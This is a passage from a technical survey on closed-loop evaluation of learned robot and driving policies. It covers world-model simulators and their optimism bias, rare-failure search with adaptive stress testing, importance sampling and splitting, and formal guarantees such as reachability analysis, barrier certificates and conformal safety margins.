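A model-based estimator learns the dynamics and costs from the recordings, then runs the new policy in the learned model. It needs no ratios, so it also works for deterministic policies. If the model's next-state probabilities are wrong by at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, in total variation, then its state distribution after $t$ steps is wrong by at most $t\varepsilon$, and its estimate of the total cost over $T$ steps is wrong by at most about $T^2\varepsilon/2$. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=100$, the error is at most about 5 out of a possible 100. As with behavior cloning, the guarantee fails if $\varepsilon$ was measured only on the recorded states. Doubly robust estimators make a first estimate with a learned model and correct it with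 the ratios. This reduces the variance if the model is good, but it still requires coverage.

### Running a policy inside a video model

A world model applies the model-based approach to camera images. Engineers usually take a video generator trained on large amounts of general video and train it further on robot recordings, until it can predict the images that follow a given sequence of robot movements. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy runs inside a world model. The policy receives a real first image and returns actions, the world model generates the images those actions would lead to, and the policy chooses its next actions based on the generated images. A complete task takes about 20 to 30 of these rounds.

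To judge whether the robot succeeded in each generated video, Ma and colleagues trained a vision-language model to grade the videos on a four-level scale. The model gave the same grade as human annotators on 87.8 percent of more than 5,000 videos and was off by two levels on less than 1 percent.

The largest comparison with real robots is *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. The study adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras and tested eight versions of a policy on five tasks, with more than 1,600 real trials. In familiar scenes, the simulated success rates were lower than the real ones but correlated strongly with them and ranked the policies well. Each run lasted only 8 seconds, and people judged the videos.

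The DeepMind team also edited the first image to add unfamiliar objects or backgrounds, then built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the video model correctly predicted that success would fall least with distractor objects, more with a new background, and most with a new object to pick up. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but across only a handful of conditions.

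Later studies report anything from near-perfect agreement to none between world models and the reference used to test them. *PlayWorld* (2026) and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) compared their world models with real robots. *PrimeSim* (2026), *DreamTrue* (2026) and *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used conventional simulators as the reference, which is cheaper but doesn't show whether the world models match reality.

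| Study | Reference | Actions come from | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PlayWorld* | Real robot, 20 runs per policy | Policy, reacting to generated images | 0.88 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real robots, 6 policies, 90 runs each | Recorded runs, apparently | 0.98 |
| *PrimeSim* | Simulator, 8 policies, 300 runs each | Policy, reacting to generated images | 0.99 |
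| *DreamTrue* | Simulator, 4 policies, 240 runs in all | Recorded runs, apparently | 0.94 (ranks) |
| *WorldFailBench*, best of seven models | Simulator, 5 policies, 50 runs per task and policy | Policy, reacting to generated images | 0.60 |

The highest figure against real robots is 0.98, but the world model in that test received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image. If those actions came from the real runs, errors in the generated images could not affect the robot's next action. The test would then measure how well the model predicts video, without the feedback that a closed-loop test should include.

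The 0.60 correlation comes from a stricter calculation. Zhang and colleagues correlated the five policies' success rates within each task and averaged over 20 tasks, whereas *PrimeSim* pooled ten tasks and chose policies whose success rates ranged from 29 to 85 percent. Noise can't explain all of the shortfall, because repeating the simulator runs gave a correlation of 0.94. Two of the seven world models had negative correlations.

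The errors in the success rates also go in both directions. The Veo-based simulator made policies look worse than they were. In *PrimeSim*, a simpler comparison model underestimated the success rates of the three best policies by 12 to 18 percentage points. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) found that both of the models it tested made tasks too easy, though with only five real runs per task and policy. In *DreamTrue*, the baseline's estimated success rates fit the line $0.919p+0.087$, where $p$ is the true success rate. A policy that succeeds 10 percent of the time would score about 18 percent, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time would score about 91 percent. Adding the same number of points to every score would not remove such errors.

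### Success where reality gives failure

Robot recordings mostly show successful demonstrations. Suppose a weak policy closes its gripper beside a cup instead of around it. A world model trained on such recordings may still show the cup rising, because its training data contains many closing grippers followed by rising cups and few followed by an empty hand. The policy then receives an image of a cup in its gripper and carries on with the task. Its mistake has taken the world model outside its training data, and the generated images return it to familiar states instead of the missed grasp it would have faced in reality, perhaps for the first time.

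In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) call this tendency optimism bias and define it as the share of failing action sequences for which the model shows success. They suggest that a world model relies more on its expectation of what usually happens in a scene than on the robot's actions. They found the bias in all 12 model configurations they tested.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, tested world models on actions known to fail. They altered successful demonstrations, for instance by opening the gripper too early, and ran the altered actions to see what happened. In simulation, a model trained further on its usual data gave a success estimate above 0.5 for 80 percent of 484 failing sequences. On a physical arm, a video model trained on successes predicted an ending closer to the successful outcome for 27 of 30 failing sequences.

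Training on the altered runs, both failed and successful, reduced the first figure to 38 percent on average over four retrained models. On the arm, two retrained models still predicted success-like endings for 10 and 12 of the 30 failures. Xu and colleagues also tried the same number of ordinary policy failures in place of altered demonstrations, with the same amount of training. The model learned much less from these about which actions fail, presumably because they don't show a success and a failure from the same starting point.

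A model can also look less optimistic just by predicting failure more often. On one group of long tasks, the retrained model gave a high estimate to only 2.5 percent of failing sequences, but it also rejected 99 percent of the successful ones.

Errors also build up over time. Ma and colleagues generated 40-second runs and found that those from standard video models often began plausibly, but then the viewpoint drifted and objects changed identity. Appearance is a doubtful guide to which model will do better. Ma and colleagues report a correlation of 0.78 between visual quality and their score for how well a world model works as an evaluator, but that score is itself higher for cleaner videos. Background steadiness correlated negatively with the score, because a frozen video has a perfectly steady background but doesn't respond to any action.

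### Which conclusions survive?

Let $p$ be a policy's true success rate, $h$ the share of its failures that the world model turns into successes, and $m$ the share of its successes that the model turns into failures. Mistakes by the judge can count towards both. The predicted success rate is

$$q=(1-m)p+h(1-p)=h+(1-m-h)p .$$

If $h$ and $m$ are the same for every policy and add up to less than 1, better policies always score higher, and the scores correlate perfectly with the true success rates even if every score is wrong. For one retrained model, Xu and colleagues measured $h=0.30$ and $m=0.38$ on their altered demonstrations. If those rates also held for whole runs, a policy with a true success rate of 90 percent would score 59 percent, and one with 30 percent would score 40 percent. Before retraining, the rates were 0.80 and 0.31, which add up to more than 1, so the better policy would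 have scored lower.

A world model can misrank policies if it misses more of one policy's failures than another's. Suppose policy A succeeds 80 percent of the time and the model scores a tenth of its failures as successes. Policy B succeeds 70 percent of the time, but the model scores half of its failures as successes because they look unlike anything in its training data. If the model never scores a success as a failure, A gets 82 percent and B gets 85. World models are therefore safer for comparing successive versions of one policy, which probably fail in similar ways, than for comparing policies of different designs, though even between versions the differences have to be large.

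Testers can also use a world model to screen for failures, if they check what they find. The DeepMind team used edited scenes to look for dangerous behavior. In one video the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and in another it closed a laptop with scissors lying on it. The team then reproduced both failures on the real robot with props. A confirmed failure is useful even if the world model is often wrong, but finding none is weak evidence of safety when the model tends to miss failures.

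The same tendency makes world models poor at measuring robustness. Zhang and colleagues chose 60 pairs of nearly identical scenes. In each pair, a policy's success rate in the simulator differed by at least 30 percentage points between the two scenes. The seven world models understated the difference in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100 percent to 0. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a drop of 20 percentage points.

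Learned simulators are also unreliable for diagnosing failures. In a block-sorting task, the policy FastWAM failed to grasp the small block in 66 percent of simulator runs. In one world model, it failed to grasp the block in 6 percent of runs and failed to place it in 46 percent. An engineer who relied on the world model would have tried to fix placing instead of grasping.

An absolute success rate needs some real trials. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) corrects simulated scores by a method called prediction-powered inference, and *Beyond Binary Success* sets out a similar procedure. Testers draw starting conditions at random and run a random subset of them both in reality and in simulation. With $Y_i$ for the real result and $f_i$ for the simulated one, the estimate is

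$$\hat p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i),$$

where the first average covers $N$ simulation-only runs and the second covers the $n$ pairs. The second term cancels the simulator's average error, whatever its size or direction.

Suppose a world model predicts success in 70 percent of 1,000 runs. In 50 paired trials, the real robot succeeds 40 times, and the model predicts success in 34 of those 40 trials and in none of the 10 where the robot fails. The robot's success rate in the paired trials is therefore 80 percent and the model's is 68 percent. Adding the 12-point difference to the model's 70 percent gives an estimate of 82 percent. Its standard error is about 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 for the 50 real trials alone, so the 1,000 generated runs reduce the error as much as about 19 more real trials would. If the model's outcomes differed from the robot's more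 often, this gain would disappear.

This correction is of little use for rare accidents. If a policy fails once in 10,000 runs and the world model wrongly predicts failure in 1 percent of the successful ones, the predicted failure rate is about a hundred times too high, and it would hardly change if the model missed every real failure. Fifty paired trials would almost certainly include no real accident, so they could reveal the false alarms but not the missed failures.

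## How are rare closed-loop failures found and counted?

A policy that completes $n$ test runs without a failure may still fail in use. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. This chance falls to 5 percent when $p$ is about $3/n$, so $3/n$ is a 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. Medical researchers use this bound, called the "rule of three", for side effects that never appeared in a trial, as *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* explains.

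Showing that a policy fails less than once in a million rollouts takes about three million rollouts without a failure. Even a policy that fails once in ten million rollouts has a 26 percent chance of failing at least once during that test. Measuring the failure rate takes even more rollouts. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) gives a formula by which estimating a failure rate $p$ with relative error $\epsilon$ takes about $(1-p)/(p\epsilon^2)$ rollouts. For a rate of one in a million and an error of 10 percent, that is 100 million rollouts.

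*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,000 simulated runs of a commercial truck planner in which another vehicle cut in ahead of the truck. The runs took 26 hours, so three million would take one machine about four and a half years. Testers can use many machines, but they have to repeat the runs after every update. None of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision, which only shows that the collision rate in this scenario is probably below 0.15 percent. Two search methods each found collisions within 1,000 runs of the same planner.

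### A second learner chooses the disturbances

One of those methods was adaptive stress testing, which Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied to an aircraft collision-avoidance system. It treats the search for failures as a sequential decision problem. The tested policy becomes part of the environment, and a second learner chooses the disturbances. At each step this learner picks a disturbance $a_t$, the simulator applies it, the tested policy reacts, and the learner receives a reward. Warner and colleagues use

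$$r_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if the run ends in a collision}\\ -\alpha-c\,d_{\min} & \text{if it ends without one}\\ \log p(a_t) & \text{at every other step,}\end{cases}$$

where $p(a_t)$ is the probability density of the disturbance under a model of ordinary conditions, $d_{\min}$ is the smallest distance between the vehicles during the run, and $\alpha$ and $c$ are positive constants. The logarithms add up to the log-probability of the whole sequence of disturbances. Among sequences that cause a collision, the most probable one therefore earns the highest total. The distance term gives credit for near misses, without which nearly every early run would earn the same large penalty.

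*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) uses a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing at about 11 metres per second. A version of the IDM rule controls the car and ignores anyone who isn't yet in the road. At each step the learner sets six numbers: the pedestrian's acceleration in two directions, and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the model of ordinary conditions, people usually hold their course.

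In one version, the pedestrian started 4 metres from the middle of the lane and walked towards it at 1.4 metres per second. The learner hardly had to change anything to cause a collision, because the pedestrian kept walking and the car responded only once they were in the road, too late to avoid them. When the pedestrian started 2 metres closer, the learner had to turn them towards the car to cause a collision. The total penalty for improbable disturbances was 1.7 in the first case and 62 in the second. One repair for the first case could be to make the car watch people who are still on the pavement.

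### Disturbances that respond to the policy

Benchmarks usually fix a disturbance, such as fog, before the run, so it does not respond to the policy. Other methods use a recording to design the disturbance. Theocharous and colleagues send a vehicle towards a point on the recorded car's path, timed to arrive when the recorded car does. This works only if the tested policy roughly keeps to the recorded schedule. The fastest vehicles travel at 30 kilometres per hour, or about 8 metres per second, so one may already have passed if the policy arrives a second late. *Driving in Corner Case* (2025) records a first episode, uses it to select a dangerous path for a nearby vehicle, and applies that path in a second episode.

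*One Diffusion Model, Two Roles* (2026) tests a planner in the nuPlan simulator against a hostile vehicle controlled by a generative model. The planner and the hostile vehicle react to each other during the run, so if the planner slows down, the other vehicle can slow down too. This can expose failures that a scripted vehicle would not, but it can also force a crash that no driver could prevent.

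A disturbance that makes one policy fail may not make its successor fail. Warner and colleagues' trained learner still caused a collision in every run when they moved the cut-in point 5 metres either way, but the planner stayed the same. An updated planner would brake at different moments, so old failures are useful as regression tests but can't replace a new search.

### Small errors that last

A large error on one frame may have no lasting effect if the next frame is correct and the policy steers back. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested representative existing methods for hiding objects from a car's detector. None caused a collision or a traffic violation in closed loop, though versions designed around the whole driving system were more effective. Conversely, *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) found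 perception errors that looked harmless by the usual measures but made planners fail.

Several small errors can also be a more probable cause of failure than one large error. If nothing corrects the steering, ten frames with a one-degree error turn the example car about as far as one frame with a ten-degree error. Suppose steering errors are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of one degree. Compared with no error, the ten small errors lower the log-probability by 5, and the single large error lowers it by 50. A search that rewards log-probability would therefore give the small errors a much higher reward.

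Koren and colleagues used a different penalty, $\log(1+M)$, where $M$ measures how many standard deviations a disturbance is from the expected one. The ten small errors then receive a total penalty of 6.9 and the large one 2.4, so the search now favors the large error. The choice of penalty can therefore determine whether a search finds a slow drift or a sudden shock.

In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) altered the live sensor data of a self-driving Volkswagen Passat on a city street at 20 kilometres per hour. Simulated raindrops caused a mean squared steering error of 0.80 on recorded data, yet the car finished its route with them at the highest severity. A blur that imitates frosted glass caused an error of only 0.23 on recorded data, but the car steered off course at the three highest severities. At a lower severity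 it finished, but strayed 1.29 metres from its normal path on average, more than in any other successful camera test.

A second driving system, which used laser scans, gave similar results. Randomly thinning the scans removed about a quarter of object detections, but the car still finished at the highest severity. Impulse noise removed less than 4 percent of detections, but the car failed at every severity. Lambertenghi and colleagues observed parked vehicles briefly vanishing and reappearing in the detector's output during real runs, which may have kept the planner from settling on a path. Most of these outcomes seem to come from a single run, so individual comparisons could be due to chance. Disturbances can also prevent failures. *ReasonBreak* (2026) reports that when an undisturbed run was unsafe, adding a disturbance sometimes moved the car away from the original incident.

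### From failures to a failure rate

In Warner and colleagues' final test, adaptive stress testing made the truck collide in 94.6 percent of runs. This is not an estimate of how often the truck would crash in use, because the learner chose disturbances that cause crashes. Importance sampling corrects for that choice. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of a disturbance sequence $x$ in ordinary conditions and $q(x)$ its density under the search, the estimated failure rate is

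$$\hat P=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1[x_i\text{ causes a failure}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)} .$$

When a search makes a failure a thousand times more common, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Lipkis and Agogino (2023), in *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling*, propose training a learner to cause failures and using it to decide where to sample.

Suppose a car leaves its lane only when a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, which happens in about one run in a million. A tester draws gusts from a normal distribution centred on 4.75 instead of 0, so about half the runs fail. The tester then weights each failure by the gust's probability density under the original distribution divided by its density under the shifted one. With these weights, about 540 runs give the failure rate to within 10 percent, while direct testing would need 100 million.

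Suppose that equally strong gusts from the right also push the car out of its lane. The true failure rate is then two in a million, but the tester's distribution almost never produces a gust from the right, so the estimate stays at one in a million. Nothing in the 540 runs would reveal the mistake. A search that keeps finding one kind of failure is therefore a poor basis for estimating the overall failure rate. The weights can also vary enormously over long rollouts, as they do when one reweights recorded runs.

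Multilevel splitting avoids these weights by breaking a rare failure into a series of less rare events. A tester chooses a measure of danger, such as the smallest distance to another vehicle, and a series of levels leading to a collision. If $E_k$ is the event that a run reaches level $k$, and $E_0$ includes every run, then

$$P(\text{failure})=\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(E_k\mid E_{k-1}).$$

Suppose the levels are 3 metres, 2 metres, 1 metre and contact, and that a tenth of the rollouts at each stage reach the next level. Out of 1,000 rollouts, about 100 come within 3 metres. The tester saves the simulator's state when each of these reaches that distance, then starts 1,000 new rollouts from the saved states with new random numbers. About 100 of these come within 2 metres. After two more rounds, about 100 rollouts end in a collision, and the estimated rate is $0.1^4=0.0001$.

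The procedure takes 4,000 rollouts. Direct testing with the same number would find 0.4 failures on average. If the rollouts in each round were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of 19 percent, and direct testing would need about 278,000 rollouts to match it. In practice, many late rollouts branch from the same few early ones, so the error is larger. Estimating a failure rate of one in a million would take six such levels.

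*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the efficiency of importance splitting depends strongly on the choice of levels. Distance to other vehicles, for instance, would be a poor measure for a car that tends to drift off an empty road. Practitioners in *From Research to Practice* (2026) say that companies already use similar methods and that a key limitation is the large number of variables in a traffic scenario.

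### Failure searches on real driving software

Norden and colleagues used splitting in 2019 to test OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system that had driven more than 10 million miles. They varied the weather and the behavior of five other vehicles on a simulated motorway, and counted a failure when the time to collision fell below a tenth of a second. They estimated about one failure per 10,000 ten-second runs, or one per 1,250 miles. For failures this rare, splitting reduced the variance of the estimate by up to a factor of ten compared with the same number of direct runs. The reference failure rate came from about 160,000 direct runs, which would contain only about 16 failures, so it was uncertain by roughly 25 percent.

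In some of the crashes, low sun blinded the camera. The vision system correctly signaled that the position of the car ahead was uncertain, but the planner gave that uncertainty too little weight and accelerated into the car. Testing either part alone would not have revealed this failure.

| Study | Simulator | Policy | Failures found | Check on a real vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norden and colleagues, 2019 | CARLA | OpenPilot, without radar | About 1 in 10,000 runs, mostly in low sun or rain | None |
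| Warner and colleagues, 2026 | Object Sim | Commercial truck planner | 94.6% of 300 runs with adaptive stress testing, 3.1% with a diffusion model | None |
| Lambertenghi and colleagues, 2026 | None | Camera-based steering network and laser-based system | Lane departures and collisions at various severities | All driving tests on a real car |

Warner and colleagues' second method trains a diffusion model to produce dangerous sensor noise. Each round keeps the 30 percent of noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together and retrains the model on them. This method found far fewer collisions than adaptive stress testing, but the collisions it found were more varied and much more probable under the noise model. The truck planner combines rules with optimization, so these results show that the search methods work on a strong planner but don't show how a learned one would fail.

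Any estimated rate also depends on the model of ordinary conditions. In the example with gusts from the left, if the standard deviation of real gusts is 10 percent larger than in the simulation, the true failure rate is nearly eight in a million instead of one. Running more simulations from the same model can't correct this error.

### Could any policy have avoided the crash?

Critics object that a search for crashes will find some that would never happen or that no driver could prevent. Koren and colleagues' results partly support this objection. In two of their three scenarios, they blamed the pedestrian for the collisions and concluded that these collisions gave the car's designers no guidance.

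Penalties for improbable disturbances address the first complaint, but they can make the search less effective. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) notes this tradeoff between strict realism and a search only for danger, which can produce unrealistic behavior. The penalty can also rule out realistic disturbances. Warner and colleagues score sensor noise separately at each step, which makes a lasting error in one direction look extremely improbable, even though a badly calibrated sensor could produce one.

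To exclude unavoidable crashes, Theocharous and colleagues keep a scenario only if their software can find a path or a braking response that avoids the collision. The check uses a simplified model of how cars move, so some of these manoeuvres might be impossible on a real road. Warner and colleagues instead calculate how hard the truck would have had to brake. They classified four of the nine collisions found with the diffusion model as unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, and the other five as planner failures.

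That classification may understate the planner's responsibility. On average, the required braking exceeded the limit only 0.23 seconds before impact. Unless the other vehicle entered the lane at that moment, braking slightly earlier might have prevented the crash. A fairer check would give another policy the same noisy inputs and see whether it avoids the collision. Lee's differential version of adaptive stress testing makes this comparison during the search, looking for disturbances under which one system fails and another does not. This excludes crashes that no policy could avoid, but those still belong in an estimate of the overall crash rate, since passengers are exposed to them too.

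## What can be guaranteed about a learned controller in closed loop?

Tests can show that failures are rare, but they can't rule them out. A mathematical proof can, because it covers every state in a region rather than a sample. The proof needs a model of how the machine moves and a limit on the model's error. It can cover states missing from the training data, so policy-induced shift doesn't undermine it directly. The shift can still undermine it indirectly, because engineers usually fit the model to data too, and a new controller may take the machine to states where the model's error exceeds the limit.

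### Pushing a set of states through the loop

Reachability analysis works like a simulation that starts from a set of states instead of a single one. At each step, software bounds the network's outputs over the current set, then uses the dynamics to compute a set containing every possible next state. If none of these sets overlaps a forbidden region, no run from the starting set can enter that region within the steps computed.

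The computed sets are usually too large, and the excess can grow at every step. If a network controlling the earlier machine, $x' = 1.2x+u$, has learned the expert's response $u=-0.5x$ exactly, and the state starts anywhere between −1 and 1, the true range of states shrinks by 30 percent a step. Simple interval arithmetic tracks only that $x$ is between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5. It ignores that they always have opposite signs, so it includes $x=1$ with $u=0.5$ and gives a next range of −1.7 to 1.7.

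Better tools track how the action depends on the state. If a tool bounds the network's output by $-0.5x \pm 0.03$, a state range of $\pm r$ becomes $\pm(0.7r+0.03)$ after one step. The table shows the largest deviation each method allows.

| Steps | True | Separate intervals | Line plus error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 1.7 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 14 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 202 | 0.13 |

The line method also gives a guarantee with no time limit. After one step, every state is between −0.73 and 0.73, which is inside the starting range, so the same argument applies at every later step.

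Splitting the starting range into smaller pieces helps less. With 100 pieces, interval arithmetic still multiplies the width of each piece by 1.7 at every step, so after ten steps each piece allows deviations of about 2. With four state variables, 100 pieces per variable would make 100 million boxes. If a computed box overlaps the forbidden region, that doesn't prove that the controller is unsafe, because the overlapping part may contain no state that the machine can reach.

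Developers compare their verification tools in a yearly competition for control systems that contain neural networks. According to *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), five tools were run on 12 benchmarks that year, and returning tools ran up to ten times faster than before. The 2026 competition had four tools and again used 12 benchmarks. A camera-based driving policy poses a further problem because the software would need a model of every image the camera could produce from a given set of positions, in any light and traffic.

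### Certificates that replace the horizon

A Lyapunov function $V$ assigns each state a number that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If every step reduces this number by at least a fixed fraction $c$,

$$V(x')\le(1-c)\,V(x),$$

then after $t$ steps it is at most $(1-c)^t$ times its starting value, so the machine approaches the target. A barrier function $h$ is positive or zero in safe states and negative elsewhere. It has to satisfy

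$$h(x')\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which means that a run with $h\ge 0$ at the start can never make $h$ negative. Neither condition requires anyone to compute where the machine will be at step 50.

A Lyapunov function can distinguish between the one-variable machine's gains of −0.21 and −0.19, which look almost the same on validation data. With $V=x^2$, the gain −0.21 meets the condition because it multiplies $V$ by 0.98 at each step, while −0.19 fails because it multiplies $V$ by 1.02.

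A network can satisfy the condition at every sampled state and violate it in between, so a verifier has to account for the states between samples. For the expert's gain of −0.5 and $c=0.4$, the condition requires $-0.11x^2\le 0$. Between −1 and 1, the slope of the left side is at most 0.22 in magnitude. At $x=0.1$ its value is −0.0011, so a check there also covers every state within 0.005, and a grid with a spacing of 0.01 certifies everything from 0.1 to 1. At $x=0.01$ the spacing would have to be 0.0001, and it keeps shrinking closer to the target, so the area immediately around the target needs separate treatment. With four variables and 200 grid points for each, the grid would have 1.6 billion points. Many verifiers instead compute bounds over boxes of states and split only the boxes where the bound is inconclusive.

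The guarantee also covers less than the region checked, because the machine could leave that region while $V$ is still falling, and nobody has checked the condition outside. It covers only runs that start in a set of the form $V\le V_{\max}$ that lies entirely inside the checked region, since the machine can't leave such a set while $V$ is falling.

When the model $\hat f$ is imperfect, the conditions need a margin. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*, use the barrier condition

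$$h(\hat f(x,u))-L_h r\ge(1-\gamma)\,h(x)$$

for systems that move in steps, where $r$ is the largest model error and $L_h$ limits how fast $h$ changes with the state. At each moment, a safety filter looks for the action that satisfies this condition and is closest to the one the learned policy proposed.

Deploying a controller can invalidate the assumptions behind its stability proof. Ramadan and Anitescu (2025), in *Dampening parameter distributional shifts under robust control and gain scheduling*, consider a common method that describes a machine by several linear models and finds one controller, with one stability certificate, for all of them. That controller also stabilizes every mixture of the models. But if the real machine is nonlinear, the controller may take it to states that no mixture describes. In their example system, how strongly an action affects the system depends on the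 state.

Ramadan and Anitescu's remedy adds a penalty when the predicted spread of states and actions differs from the spread in the data. The penalty never makes a solvable design problem unsolvable. But it discourages distribution shift without setting a limit on it, and it assumes that states and actions are roughly normally distributed.

### What an imitator's guarantee assumes

Proofs for imitation learning have to exclude cases where small errors grow exponentially. Al Makdah, Krishnan and Pasqualetti (2021), in *Learning Lipschitz Feedback Policies from Expert Demonstrations*, do this without knowing the dynamics. They assume that the next state changes at a bounded rate with the current state and action, and that some policy with bounded slope can bring the system to rest exponentially fast. The expert policy must also have bounded slope and be optimal for a smooth, strongly convex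 cost. The demonstrations start from points drawn uniformly at random from a ball around the resting state.

Training minimizes the usual imitation loss but caps the slope of the learned policy at a value $\alpha$. If the expert's slope is at most $\ell$, the policy's error at a distance $d$ from a recorded state exceeds its error at that state by at most $(\alpha+\ell)d$. Al Makdah and colleagues use this kind of limit to bound the error over the whole ball. If that bound is small enough, the machine stays inside the ball and its extra cost is bounded.

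Smoothness alone would not be enough, since the failing clones in Simchowitz and colleagues' construction are also smooth. The even spread of starting points prevents this failure, because the recordings then show how the expert responds to displacements in every direction. Such coverage requires a lot of data. Placing a recorded state within 0.1 of every point in a ball of radius 1 takes at least 10,000 states for a state with four variables and a trillion for one with twelve.

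Al Makdah and colleagues use the cap to make policies less sensitive to false measurements, but in their simulations this made the policies perform worse under normal conditions. They also warn that a robust policy doesn't guarantee a robust closed loop. For example, if the one-variable machine's policy is $u=-kx$ and the measurement of $x$ is always wrong by $z$, the machine settles $kz/(k-0.2)$ from its target for gains $k$ between 0.2 and 1.2, and doesn't settle for gains below 0.2. Lowering $k$ from 0.5 to 0.3 makes each action less sensitive to the error, but the machine ends up $3z$ from the target instead of $1.7z$.

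Gahlawat and colleagues assume more about the dynamics so that they can also handle external disturbances. Their model must be accurate on the expert's recorded runs, and any two runs of the model under the expert must converge. They also need known limits on how fast the unknown forces and random disturbances grow with the state. Their measure of failure is the largest expected distance, over time, between the real machine and the expert's run in the model. By the triangle inequality, it is at most

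$$\Upsilon_{\text{policy}}+\Upsilon_{\text{uncertainty}},$$

where $\Upsilon_{\text{policy}}$ compares the clone with the expert in the model and $\Upsilon_{\text{uncertainty}}$ compares the real machine with the clone's run in the model. A separate layer of the controller limits each term.

The imitation layer matches the expert's actions and their derivatives, which describe how the actions would change if the state changed slightly. Matching derivatives would reveal the error in the clone that learned $u=-0.1x$ from an expert using $u=-0.5x$, because the clone's derivative is wrong by 0.4 everywhere. It would also distinguish Simchowitz and colleagues' two look-alike machines, whose experts respond differently to a displacement that never occurs in the recordings. With $n$ demonstrations, $\Upsilon_{\text{policy}}$ shrinks roughly as $\log n/n$. The derivatives are difficult to obtain,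 because a recording of a human driver contains the steering angle at each moment but not what the angle would have been if the car were 10 centimetres to the left.

The second layer runs the model alongside the machine and attributes any difference between predicted and measured states to unknown forces. It estimates these forces, smooths the estimate, and adds an action to cancel them. This layer needs no training data, so more demonstrations don't reduce $\Upsilon_{\text{uncertainty}}$.

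In a simulation with four state variables and 20 demonstrations, Gahlawat and colleagues found that the imitation layer alone became unstable under unknown forces. With both layers, the gap stayed bounded over 100 runs. The expert was a formula, so its derivatives were available. The combined bound compares the machine only with the recorded demonstrations, not with all the runs the expert might have made.

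### A safety margin that changes its own data

These methods need a limit on model error, which in practice has to be estimated. Conformal prediction can estimate it without assuming a particular distribution. To find a margin $r$ that the largest model error in a new run will exceed at most 10 percent of the time, a tester records the largest error in each of 99 runs and takes the 90th smallest. If the new run is exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that every ordering of the 100 runs is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has at least a 90 percent chance of being within the margin.

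Using the margin in closed loop breaks this assumption because the margin changes the safety filter, which changes the actions, and the new actions lead to states with different model errors. Dixit and colleagues' walking robot had the same problem when its newly calibrated detector changed the robot's route.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a case where the margin makes a safe controller unsafe. The model is $\dot x=u$, where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, but the real machine follows $\dot x=-(1+x)u$, so every action has the opposite effect to the predicted one. States with $x\ge 0$ are safe, and runs start between 0 and 1. The original policy always applies $u=-0.3$, which increases $x$ on the real machine, so every run is safe. Calibration over runs lasting 2 time units gives a margin of about 1.34. With this margin, the filter applies $u=1.34-0.5x$ to push $x$ up according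 to the model. This actually pushes $x$ down, and even a run that starts at 1 becomes unsafe after 0.63 time units. The model error exceeds the margin in every run, although calibration was meant to limit this to at most one run in ten.

The example shows that a larger safety margin is not always safer, because the controller uses the same faulty model to maintain it. An engineer would probably notice, however, if a model got the direction of every action wrong.

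### Limiting the shift at each update

A safer procedure changes the margin in small steps and recalibrates after each one. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a car that plans its path around a pedestrian. A simple predictor forecasts the pedestrian's path, and the car keeps an extra margin $r$ from it. A smaller $r$ lets the car pass closer, which may make the pedestrian swerve further from the forecast.

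Suppose the car has driven with margin $r_j$, and calibration on those runs gives $q_j$. Let $\kappa$ be the most that the pedestrian's deviation can grow for each metre by which the margin changes. The next margin then has to satisfy

$$r_{j+1}\ge q_j+\kappa\,|r_{j+1}-r_j| .$$

When $q_j$ is below $r_j$, the smallest solution is $(q_j+\kappa r_j)/(1+\kappa)$. With a current margin $r_j$ of 2 metres, a calibrated value $q_j$ of 1 metre and $\kappa=0.5$, the next margin is 1.33 metres. Reducing the margin straight to 1 metre would be risky, because the pedestrian might then deviate by up to 1.5 metres.

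The guarantee has two levels of probability. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the calibration runs, the next policy is safe in at least a share $1-\alpha$ of its runs, provided that a plan with the required margin exists. To get this, the method calibrates at a stricter level than $\alpha$,

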